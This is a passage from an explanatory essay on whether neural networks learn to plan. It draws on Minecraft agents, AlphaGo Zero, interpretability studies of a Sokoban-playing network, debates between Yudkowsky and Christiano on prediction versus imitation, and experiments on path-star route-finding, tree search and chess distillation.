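Imitation alone produced a weak player. Before reward training, the model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the paid players made 5.44. But it did useful things often enough for reward training to reinforce them. The videos also taught skills that became useful only later. When the researchers removed a penalty that kept the agent's behaviour close to the imitating model's, the agent obtained only the first few items, probably because it lost its later skills while practising the earlier ones.

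This is good evidence that examples help when rewards are out of reach, but weak evidence that they teach planning. The untrained network failed at holding down a button, which requires no planning. The successful agents may also have followed heuristics instead of planning, such as digging downwards once they had an iron pickaxe, and the experiment did not test for this.

### Minecraft without human examples

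A later system, Dreamer, found diamonds without any human examples. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its three networks: a world model that predicts what actions will lead to, a critic that estimates how good the results are, and an actor that chooses the actions. The world model learns from Dreamer's own play, and the actor trains on sequences that the world model predicts, 16 steps at a time. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

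All the Dreamer agents that the researchers trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed. Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, according to Scientific American (2025), although they have already had plenty of practice.

The contrast between Dreamer and Baker and colleagues' untrained network is imperfect, because Dreamer had a simpler set of actions. The researchers also chose a setting for breaking blocks so that Dreamer did not have to hold a key down for a long time, which removed the 60-bit obstacle at the start. Dreamer also earned rewards for 12 items on the way to a diamond. With these changes, trial and error took little computing. Each Dreamer agent trained for nine days on one graphics processor, whereas Baker and colleagues' imitation stage took about nine days on 720 older ones.

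Dreamer's designers built in the world model and the imagined practice, so Dreamer did not discover planning by itself. It also uses them only for training. When Dreamer plays, the actor chooses each move without using the world model to look ahead. Unless the actor has developed some planning of its own, it is applying heuristics learned from imagined experience.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, used human examples again and did not need to play the game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents it as the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds entirely from existing recordings. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover the system, the recordings contained 2,500 hours of human play. The world model learned from them how the game responds to actions. The actor first imitated the players and then improved through reward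 training inside the world model.

Dreamer 4 therefore learned both what the players did and what their actions led to, which are the two things a demonstration can teach. Its world model needed recorded keypresses for only a small part of the video to learn how actions change the game, and it gained most of its knowledge from the rest of the video.

### Go without human games

In Go, a program without human examples overtook one that had them. Quanta Magazine (2017) explains that early versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by imitating 100,000 games by strong amateurs and then improved by playing against themselves. Their successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began with random moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and that it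 later beat that version 100 games to 0. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*.

Go has far more possible games than the 10²⁰ sequences in the earlier example, yet trial and error worked. One reason is that playing against itself gave the program frequent rewards. However badly two players play, one of them wins, so even a beginner's game provides up to one bit of information about which moves are better. The program's opponent improves as it does, so the games remain informative. In Minecraft, by contrast, a random player can fail indefinitely.

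The second reason is that the programmers supplied a search algorithm, which explores possible moves and replies before each turn. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict which moves this search would choose and who would win. Its predictions then guided the search, which chose better moves for the network to learn from. The network was thus imitating a planner, AlphaGo Zero's own search. This shows that human examples were unnecessary for excellent play once a search algorithm was available, but not that a network can find such an algorithm by trial and error.

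### A network that learned Sokoban from reward alone

Experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban address that question more directly, because the networks received neither examples nor a search algorithm. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level unsolvable.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network using a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019. The network sees a picture of the board and chooses one of four moves. Before each move it runs its three layers three times, and it keeps a memory from one move to the next. Each level has four boxes in a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

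The network earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 points for completing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. Training lasted 2 billion moves, with at most 120 per attempt, so the network made at least 16 million attempts. By the end, it solved 99.3 percent of ordinary test levels and 76.6 percent of a harder set.

The first sign of planning was that the network played better with more time. Researchers can give it extra time by showing it the same board repeatedly without carrying out its moves. Six of these thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, and the benefit was greatest in levels with long solutions. Without them, the network sometimes pushed its first box onto a target too early and blocked the rest of the level. But a complicated set of heuristics might also benefit from more computation, so researchers looked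 for plans in the network's internal activity.

### Reading and changing the network's plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another network of the same design and applied probes to it. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square.

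These probes did much better than probes given the board itself, so they were relying on information the network had computed. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps.

The researchers could also watch these routes develop. Arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. In some levels, a direct route appeared first, then a longer one replaced it because the direct route was impassable. In others, the network switched the boxes to different targets. Giving the network five thinking steps made the arrows better predictors of what it eventually did.

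To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. The network normally took the short one. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to the network's internal activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They tried this on 200 levels where the routes were for the player and 200 where they were for a box.

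Changing the third layer made the player take the long route and solve the level in 98.8 percent of trials, compared with 27.8 percent for random patterns of similar strength. For box routes, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent. In the illustrated examples, the rest of the plan also changed to follow the new route. The network therefore used these internal plans to choose its moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues obtained similar results on difficult levels not designed for the experiment. Their probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. On average, their interventions changed a box's direction as intended in 49 percent of cases. The network seemed to resist pushes that would obviously have trapped the box. In 82.5 percent of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked.

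At the start of a level, the network also sometimes moved in a circle without touching a box, even though every move lowered its score. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The network had apparently learned from reward training to delay irreversible moves until it had a better plan.

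### How the network chooses between routes

An internal plan that guides action doesn't have to come from internal search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a comparison between candidate plans in a neural network and didn't find one. They couldn't locate a value for each plan in the network's activity, and the thinking time that a level required didn't match the number of positions that a standard search algorithm examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network might be improving a single plan with heuristics.

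Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) revised this account after examining the network's weights more closely. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they found parts of the network's memory that work like maps of the board, each for one direction of movement. A high value on the "right" map means a box on that square should go right. Erasing what these maps had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by about 58 percent, while erasing the rest of the memory reduced it by about 11 percent.

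Routes on the maps grow as the network's weights pass high values from one square to another. If a box should go right, for example, the weights pass the high value to the next square on the right, where the box will arrive. These weights therefore contain part of a model of what pushes do. Other weights extend routes around corners or backwards from the targets. In a form of backtracking, negative values from walls and other obstacles travel back along a route and erase it, so that another can replace it.

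When two routes start from the same box, the one with the higher value suppresses the other. The researchers tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared at first, but one eliminated the other within about two moves. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

This is a simple form of internal search by the definition used here, because the network generates alternative routes, predicts where pushes will take the boxes and selects one route using those predictions. The 2024 study probably did not detect the comparison because it tested for one value per plan, whereas the values are spread over individual squares.

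The comparison is crude, though, because the values reflect whether a route avoids obstacles and reaches a target, but not how long it is. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects the box to its target first. The researchers used this to make it choose a longer one. They call the algorithm "planning-like" and found the same main components in four other networks they had trained separately.

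### What made planning easy to find in Sokoban

Gradient descent can thus find a planner without examples of plans. This counts against premise 2 in the same way as the separate origins of planning in birds and mammals. But Sokoban made a planner easier to find in several ways.

First, the network's design suits the game. It applies the same weights to every square, so what it learns about a push to the right in one place applies everywhere. Its repeated layers and memory also let it build a route over several steps of computation. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without repeated layers and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

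The training levels also favoured planning over memory. The 900,000 levels had different arrangements of walls and boxes, and the test levels were new, so a memorised solution would have been of little use, as in the maze experiments with mice.

Finally, the network could earn its first rewards by luck. The board is small and there are only four possible moves, so even random play will sometimes push a box onto a target. That reward can be misleading, because the first box may block the others, but it gives training something to reinforce. A network with random weights has no comparable chance of writing a proof, because it would have to choose hundreds of tokens correctly before earning any reward.

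For proofs, examples therefore seem necessary to get reward training started, but they don't necessarily have to be examples of planning. In Minecraft, the network first needed to learn from human players how to keep hitting a tree. Similarly, a language model may need text to write sensible attempts at all, and then learn from rewards to plan better ones. If so, pretraining could be necessary even though the model learns to plan from rewards.

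## Whether predicting a planner's words requires planning

The mechanism reading of the argument depends on the premise that a network must plan to predict planners' words well. If that is true, pretraining could produce a planning mechanism without rewards. One difficulty is that most of what planners write doesn't show them planning.

### What finished text leaves out

The technology writer Steve Newman, discussing GPT-4 in *Process vs. Product*, points out that a model's training text may include every Sherlock Holmes story but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots. It also includes working computer code, but little of the debugging it required.

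Newman compares this with long multiplication. Children learn a procedure for it in school, but text mostly contains just the results, such as 3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679. GPT-4 got this product wrong all ten times he asked. Four of the eight digits are easy to guess. Rounding to 3,500 × 5,600 gives 19.6 million, which suggests that the answer starts with 196, and 3 × 3 gives the final 9. The middle four digits depend on nearly every digit of both numbers, and getting them right takes something close to the full calculation.

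Developers can record some of the missing process. Newman describes a Google tool that learned from the sequence of edits programmers made. Starting from an empty file, it first wrote a working skeleton and then added functions one by one, much as a programmer would. But the recordings didn't capture what a programmer was thinking during five minutes away from the keyboard. Newman also doubted that language models would soon talk themselves through complex tasks step by step, but many now do so after reward training.

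But a network may not need a record of the process. Training rewards it only for predicting the middle digits, so it may learn its own way of calculating them. The Sokoban networks developed a planning procedure without seeing anyone else's. The question is how strongly predicting finished text pushes a network to develop one.

### Why prediction can be harder than writing

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that training to predict human text pushes a model very strongly toward greater capability. He says a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer, so training on human text doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it.

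Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, and one entry reads "8051, 83, 97". The writer chose 83 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8051 first, so it has to factor the number to predict 83. Someone using trial division would try 22 smaller primes before reaching 83. With much larger primes, the entry is still easy to write but far harder to predict, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT model to predict it.

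Text about a plan often gives the result before the choices that produced it, which makes those choices hard to predict. If a blog post is titled "Leeds to Brighton before noon", predicting the trains it lists means finding trains that reach Brighton before noon. A perfect predictor would need to do something very like planning.

The predictor also has less time than the writer. A person can spend an hour composing a rap verse, but the model has to predict each word in a single forward pass, which Yudkowsky puts at roughly 200 steps for GPT-4. Writers also make mistakes without trying to, but the model has to predict those mistakes. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, so he would be surprised if GPT models ended up thinking as humans do.

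### Why a hard task doesn't guarantee a capable network

Perfect prediction may require planning, but no network predicts perfectly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, illustrates the problem with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's next move. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without learning anything about encryption.

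Pretraining also gives a network partial credit for spreading its probability over several plausible words. Suppose a traveller compares four trains for ten minutes and then writes "I took the 8:15". A network that makes no comparison can give each of the four departure times a probability of 25 percent. Its loss on the time is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so planning could reduce the loss by at most 2 bits here. The network can predict most of the surrounding words without planning. Newman cites a Microsoft researcher's estimate that reasoning comes up only once in every 20 or 30 words. But small reductions like this are possible across a huge number of texts, and they make up more of what is left to learn once a network has mastered grammar and style.

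A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay objects that its title is about what GPT models are, while its argument is only about the task they train on. Yudkowsky has endorsed a narrower reading, that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. On this reading, the essay rebuts the idea of a ceiling at human level but doesn't show that any particular network plans.

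Another critic points out that a network has limited computing power and will use it where it helps most. Systematic mistakes are worth trying to predict, unlike random slips, and the simplest way to predict them is often to imitate the process that causes them. If a pupil always forgets to carry the one, for example, a network can predict the pupil's answers by adding in the same faulty way. By the same reasoning, a network might predict a planner's choices by planning, if that takes less computing power than the alternatives.

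### Imitating a planner or planning to imitate

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where a trained network is itself an optimizer, meaning roughly that it looks for whatever does best by some standard. A network that searches internally would be one example. Yudkowsky thinks that training on human thoughts would, in the limit, produce a powerful optimizer that works out how to imitate them. Christiano replies that optimization and imitation could be connected in two ways.

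A model may optimize because it imitates people who optimize. When asked for a route to Brighton, it writes what a careful traveller would write. It lists two routes, compares their times and chooses the faster one, so its choice is good for the same reason the traveller's would be.

Alternatively, a model may imitate because it is optimizing. To guess the traveller's next word, it considers several possibilities for what the traveller has in mind and works out which best fits the text so far. It would do the same for poems and shopping lists, because its goal is accurate prediction. Christiano expects most real systems to be messier than either description.

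In 2022, he judged that language models strongly appeared to optimize by imitating. His reason was that people could get them to solve a problem much more easily by having them imitate a person solving it than by writing a text whose next words depended on the solution. He regarded this as evidence about the models of that time and accepted that stronger ones might work differently.

Christiano later suggested comparing two ways a model can predict the outcome of a news story. It can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict the written reasoning of a person trying to work it out. If the written reasoning leads to better answers, some of the model's ability probably comes from copying useful human steps. He expected each method to have advantages, since models pick up knowledge about news stories that people lack.

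This test doesn't isolate copying, though, because writing out the reasoning also gives the model many more forward passes. The extra passes would also help a model that had developed its own way of reasoning.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano reads Yudkowsky as doubting that imitating human thoughts could produce powerful systems, because too much human thinking isn't expressed in words, though Yudkowsky's comment about a powerful optimizer shows he accepts that it could. Christiano calls the doubt "fairly plausible" but far from obvious. He thinks models might learn much of how to think by predicting people, even if language is a "uselessly shallow shadow of human thought", because the feedback comes so quickly. Pretraining gives a network feedback on every token, while a person may wait years to learn whether a long-term plan worked.

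### Whether training favours simplicity or speed

Respondents to Christiano dispute which kind of model gradient descent is more likely to find. One assumes that training favours simple explanations, so that each additional bit needed to describe a possible model halves its initial weight. A detailed copy of a human brain would take an enormous number of bits, but a compact optimizer might work out much of how people think from general knowledge about the world, including how humans evolved. Training would then favour the model that optimizes in order to imitate, although the respondent didn't think the models of 2022 had reached that point.

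Another respondent objects that a procedure can be short to describe but slow to run. Gradient descent takes only a few lines of mathematics, yet training a large model with it takes a lot of computation. A network has to produce each prediction within its fixed number of layers, which rules out many procedures that are short to describe.

A further reply is that gradient descent doesn't directly reward a network for speed. A procedure that needs 70 layers is as good as one that needs 10, if the network has at least 70. The number of layers therefore limits which procedures the network can learn, and which of those it does learn may depend largely on their simplicity.

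### Routes between 1,000 towns

Suppose a network has to predict the next town on the best route between any two of 1,000 towns. Each town has four roads on average, so there are 2,000 roads. Naming one of 1,000 towns takes about 10 bits.

A network could store a table of answers, with one entry for each of the 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 combinations of start and goal. It could instead store a list of roads and their lengths, together with a procedure that searches the list. It could also use a heuristic, such as "take the road that points most nearly towards the goal", which requires a list of roads and the position of each town.

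| Method | Information stored | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Table of routes | Next town for each start and goal | 10 million bits |
| Road list and search | Both ends and length of each road (30 bits per road), plus a short program (4,000 bits) | 64,000 bits |
| Heuristic | Both ends of each road (20 bits per road), plus the position of each town (20 bits per town) | 60,000 bits |

The table takes up about 150 times as much space as the road list and search procedure, so a strong preference for short descriptions would heavily favour search. Search also works for journeys nobody has written about, whereas the table can contain only answers the network has learned.

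Search wouldn't have a clear advantage over the heuristic of heading straight for the destination. The heuristic is about as short to describe and much quicker to apply. It goes wrong where a river or mountain blocks the direct way, but it may predict most steps correctly, and a network can then improve it by storing exceptions.

Large networks also have plenty of room for tables. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each holds about 1.1 trillion bits, and this table would take up about 0.001 percent of them. The pressure to compress comes mainly from having to predict so many different things.

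In habryka and dxu's dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, dxu says fixed rules are enough to play perfect noughts and crosses, but search generally beats such heuristics as problems become more complex, unless it requires too much computation. habryka says he would once have expected search to become better long before models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. But models had come close to solving them by reasoning one token at a time, which made him less sure when search becomes better.

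### How much search fits in one forward pass

A standard way to find the shortest route between two towns is to process towns one at a time, starting with the nearest. With 1,000 towns, this can take 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. A network with 80 layers can't carry out that many such steps in a single forward pass.

But a layer can do many calculations at once. Suppose the network has worked out which towns are linked by routes of up to four roads. By joining pairs of these routes, it can find which towns are linked by routes of up to eight roads, and then sixteen. Ten doublings, starting from single roads, cover routes of up to 1,024 roads, which is enough for any route through 1,000 towns that doesn't visit a town twice.

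Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can solve this kind of problem with surprisingly few layers. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough to determine whether any two points are connected on a map with up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limit rises to 2.1 billion points. Both figures fit the formula

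$$\text{layers} = 18 + 2\log_2 n$$

where n is the number of points. For 1,000 towns, this gives about 38 layers. Making the layers wider is a poor substitute for adding more of them, because the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input's length.

No fixed number of layers is likely to be enough for a model to handle maps of every size without writing out its reasoning. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that this follows from a widely held conjecture about what circuits of limited depth can compute. However, an 80-layer network's limit for determining whether a route exists is far larger than any ordinary road map.

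Finding the best route is harder than finding out whether any route exists, since it also requires comparing lengths. Many plans, such as those for a long proof or a five-year project, are harder still because their possible stages can't all be listed the way towns can. Merrill and Sabharwal's result shows only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may not find them.

### When training finds a shortcut instead

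Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, investigated which method networks learn. They trained two-layer transformers to determine whether a route connected each pair of points on a random map. Each map had 20 points, and each possible link had an 8 percent chance of being present.

The networks were almost perfect on new maps of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on maps made of two separate chains of ten points, and on maps made of two separate groups of ten points, with every point linked to all the others in its group. The networks got almost none of these maps completely right.

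Their theory suggests that the networks had learned to treat two points as connected if both have many links, which is usually correct on random maps. In the two tightly linked groups, every point has nine links, so this heuristic wrongly connects points in different groups. In the chains, no point has more than two links, so it misses real connections.

A lack of layers can't explain the failure on the chains. Ye and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer, each layer can triple the distance over which the network detects connections. With L layers it can handle distances of up to 3ᴸ links, so two layers can cover 9 links, the full length of a ten-point chain.

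The training maps caused this because some contained connected points more than 9 links apart. The network could not trace routes that long, but it could improve its score by guessing "connected" when both points had many links. The researchers showed mathematically that examples beyond the network's reach strengthen this heuristic, while examples within its reach strengthen the route-tracing method. When they trained only on maps within reach, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the route-tracing method.

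This result weakens the case for inferring a planning mechanism from Yudkowsky's argument. He emphasises that people may spend hours on text that a network has to predict in a fixed number of layers. If the network can't fit that work into its layers, it may learn shortcuts from such text instead of the writer's method. It would learn the method better from simpler plans, whose searches are short enough to fit in a forward pass. Maps of 20 points are very different from human writing, but the experiment shows that training on harder examples doesn't necessarily lead a network to learn a better procedure.

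A network might also learn part of a search. habryka and dxu discuss AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned to predict a search algorithm's moves. dxu suspects that the network looks at least somewhat beyond the next move, while habryka says it may be a heuristic model of the search. Either kind of network could predict well, so telling them apart requires experiments on networks trained on finished routes or chess moves.

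### Whether a model of people is a model of the world

A planner also needs to know what its actions would lead to, and Sutton doubts that language models learn this. In his interview with Patel, he says that people have a model of the world, which lets them predict what will happen, and that mimicking people is not the same as having such a model. He argues that language models instead predict what a person would say, and that they don't adjust as a learner would when something unexpected happens in a conversation.

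Sutton also denies that predicting tokens is a real goal, because the predictions don't influence which tokens come next. This is true of pretraining. It may teach a network to work out what a planner would choose, but it never rewards the network for bringing about a good outcome.

He makes an exception for mathematics. The consequences of a mathematical step can be calculated, while those of a physical action have to be learned from experience, so finding a proof is more like ordinary planning.

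In the interview, Patel replies that a model will predict a user's response if asked. He adds that models working on math problems sometimes notice that an approach is wrong and start again. Sutton accepts that a model can answer a question about what will happen, but he doesn't count the answer as a prediction, because the actual outcome won't change the model.

Patel develops his reply in a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, arguing that a model of what people say can be a good starting point for learning what works. Developers have used reward training to produce models that win gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad, and he says they couldn't have done so starting from random weights. This agrees with Byrnes's point about proofs.

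He also thinks the dispute over the term "world model" is largely about words. Language models can explain biology and history flexibly and coherently. In his view, denying that they have a world model means defining the term by how a system acquired its knowledge rather than by what it can do.

Yudkowsky's examples give Patel some support. Scientists don't choose the results of their experiments, so a network that predicts the results section of a paper is partly predicting the world. Similarly, a network that predicts the last word of "The signals failed at Bedford, so we reached Brighton an hour late" has learned something about trains as well as about people who write about them.

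Knowing that signal failures cause delays is part of planning. A planner also has to use that knowledge to compare routes before choosing one. Patel's definition doesn't distinguish a model that compares routes from one that relies on many heuristics, as long as both give good answers.

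## Networks trained on finished plans: route-finding and chess

Ordinary text is poorly suited to testing whether copying plans teaches a network to plan, because nobody knows exactly which plans a language model was trained on or what the best plan would have been. Researchers have therefore trained networks on problems that a computer program can solve, such as finding a route through a diagram or choosing a chess move. Some of these networks learned to look ahead, while others learned only to continue a plan that was already started.

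### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a route-finding problem that looks trivial. Several arms lead away from a central point and never meet, and the network has to find the route from the centre to the end of one arm. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example in which three arms leave point 4:

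- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The network gets the nine links in random order, not this drawing. The list might begin with 2–7, 4–5 and 9–1, and it is followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

The easiest solution is to work backwards from 7. The only link into 7 comes from 2, the only link into 2 comes from 8, and the only link into 8 comes from the centre, 4, so the first step must be 8. Working forwards from 4 might require trying all three arms. Either way, the first step depends on the far end of the arm, so predicting this single token requires looking ahead along the whole arm, as *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) also argues.

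During training, as in pretraining, a network gets the correct earlier tokens whenever it predicts the next one. This makes most of the route easy to predict. To predict 2 after "4, 8", the network only needs to find the link that starts with 8. It can then get from 2 to 7 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer's unintended cues. The cheat fails only at the first step, because three links start with 4.

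Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer with random starting weights, the language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network with a different design. They trained each network on 200,000 maps with the same shape but different labels, until it solved those maps correctly. The table shows how often the networks found the whole route on new maps whose arms had four points beyond the centre.

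| Arms | Guessing | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 49.8% | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 9.3% |

The networks chose the first step no better than chance. When the researchers supplied a random first step on these maps, the networks followed that arm to its end at least 95 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

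### Why the first step is hard to learn

Training penalises a wrong first step, but the network never learns to get it right because working backwards takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup spoils the answer. If the network could perform any of ten operations at each of four stages, only one of the 10,000 combinations would give the right first step, and a combination with three correct stages would do no better than one with none. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

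A learner that has to make 20 correct decisions before getting any reward faces the same problem. Here, a demonstration gives the network the route, but the network still has to search for a method for finding routes.

This is an idealised picture of gradient descent, but another of Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments fits it. They trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, where the cheat was no use, and the model still did no better than guessing. So the cheat does harm by making the rest of the route too easy for the network to learn anything from it about working backwards, not by making the first step itself harder.

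### Changing what the network sees

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that the networks could solve the task if they wrote the route backwards, from the goal to the centre. Each step then has only one possible continuation, so simple lookups are enough. Accuracy rose to between 96 and 100 percent on nearly all the maps. The order matters for human text because people usually write plans in the order they will carry them out, which may not be the order in which they worked them out.

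The researchers also replaced the route in the network's input with meaningless tokens, so the network had to predict every step from the map alone. GPT-2 Large then solved 99.9 percent of the maps with two arms and 97.8 percent of those with ten. It failed on maps with 20 arms and on maps with two much longer arms. The networks with random starting weights solved only the simplest maps. On maps with five arms, GPT-2 Large learned the points nearest the goal first, which suggests that it had learned to work backwards.

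A milder change is to train the network to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on maps with two arms in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). Predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100 percent, while accuracy under ordinary training stayed at 50 percent however many maps they used.

They explain the difference with a simplified two-layer network and arms of only two points. At the centre, the network now has to predict the goal as well as the next step. This trains the first layer to find the goal in the list of links, and the second layer can then look up the point that leads to it. Ordinary training doesn't give the first layer this separate signal.

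Some developers already use this kind of training, including for the language model DeepSeek-V3, which Huang and colleagues mention. The failure on the path-star task may therefore not carry over to every model. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100 percent accuracy on path-star maps of every shape it tested, using a different method that trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. It also found that training networks to predict extra tokens made them worse at predicting the next one.

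Success also depends on how the problem is presented. Frydenlund repeated the original experiment with ten times as many maps, 2 million, and the network still failed. When he put the goal before the map and kept the links of each arm together in order, it succeeded in all 11 training runs, on maps with two to five arms. Putting the goal first did not help if the links were still shuffled.

Travel writing is usually more like the version the network could learn, because it keeps the stages of a journey together. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the path-star task a "minimal textbook adversarial example" for next-token learning. The failure shows that a network trained to copy good plans can still be unable to start one, but not how often this happens with ordinary text.

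### How many steps a network can discover

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained networks to name only the first step, using arms of one fixed length at a time. A small eight-layer transformer learned the task when the arms had three points beyond the centre, as in Frydenlund's example, but failed when they had four, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms. Adding layers didn't help.

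The researchers then tested language models without letting them write out any reasoning. The table gives the longest arms on which each model did detectably better than guessing.

| Model | How it learned the task | Points beyond the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from random weights | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training on the task | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training on the task | 5 |
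| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-4o is vastly larger than the small transformer, which has 1.6 million weights, but it could only handle arms two points longer. Size helped much more with the number of arms. The small transformer couldn't handle ten arms at all, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved ten-arm maps perfectly if the arms had three points.

Models trained on arms of six, seven or eight points did no better than guessing. Yet models trained on shorter arms could handle some of these longer arms, up to eight points in the best case. The models could therefore look further ahead than they could learn to by training directly on the longer arms. Models trained to write out the backward steps learned to handle arms of 20 points in only 20 updates to their weights.

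The lack of partial credit seems to cause these limits, because a network that trains only on long arms gets no benefit from learning to trace part of one. The number of layers doesn't explain them, since Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that a transformer with 32 layers could trace connections on larger maps than these.

### A network that works backwards through trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a network on a similar problem and got a very different result. Their maps were trees with 16 points, in which each point led to at most two others. The starting point was the root of the tree, and the goal was always the end of a branch. The network received the links in random order, along with the starting point and the goal, and learned to write the route one point at a time.

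The network was a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the entire route correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees. Memorization can't explain this, because the researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible labelled trees.

The researchers worked out how the network finds a route. Transformers move information between tokens through components called attention heads. In the first layer, a head adds the label of each link's near end to the token for its far end. The network then works backward from the goal. In each later layer, a head finds the link that leads to the current point and moves to that link's near end, so the network climbs the tree one level per layer, or five levels in all.

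Brinkmann and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the outputs of these heads between trees. If the head in the fourth layer only finds the point three levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same point there. For routes of up to five steps, the swaps left the network's performance almost unchanged.

To handle longer routes, the network uses tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, to trace pieces of route from other points in the tree at the same time, and then joins the pieces. When the researchers disrupted the stored pieces, predictions were unaffected for routes of up to four steps and hardly changed for five-step routes, but got considerably worse for longer ones.

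This small network looks ahead where it has enough layers, but otherwise relies partly on a heuristic that favours a next point that leads somewhere over a dead end. The heuristic often works on long routes because trees with long routes have few other branches.

The network chooses each step because it leads to the goal, which fits the definition of planning. This process doesn't fit the definition of internal search, because only one link leads to each point. Working backwards from the goal therefore produces only one route, and the network has no alternatives to compare.

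This network also received the correct earlier steps during training, but in a tree those steps often don't determine the next one. Wherever the route divides, the network has to use the goal to choose a branch. Choices near the end of a route take only one or two lookups, so the network can learn those first and then extend the method to earlier choices. Brinkmann and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but Huang and colleagues' results support it. Ordinary next-token training improved with more data and larger networks on trees that divided at every step, but it never did better than guessing on stars.

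A network can also write out intermediate steps instead of using more layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers on the same kind of problem. The transformers solve it by writing the route from goal to root and then reversing it.

### Chess without explicit search

Chess is much more complex than a tree of 16 points and has far too many possible positions to memorise. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could copy Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches through possible sequences of moves before it plays.

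The researchers took 10 million games that people had played online. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the player's chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have kept a single copy of the program busy for about 24 years. Their largest network, a transformer with 270 million weights and 16 layers, learned to predict the estimates. To choose a move, a program runs the network on each legal move in turn and plays

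$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

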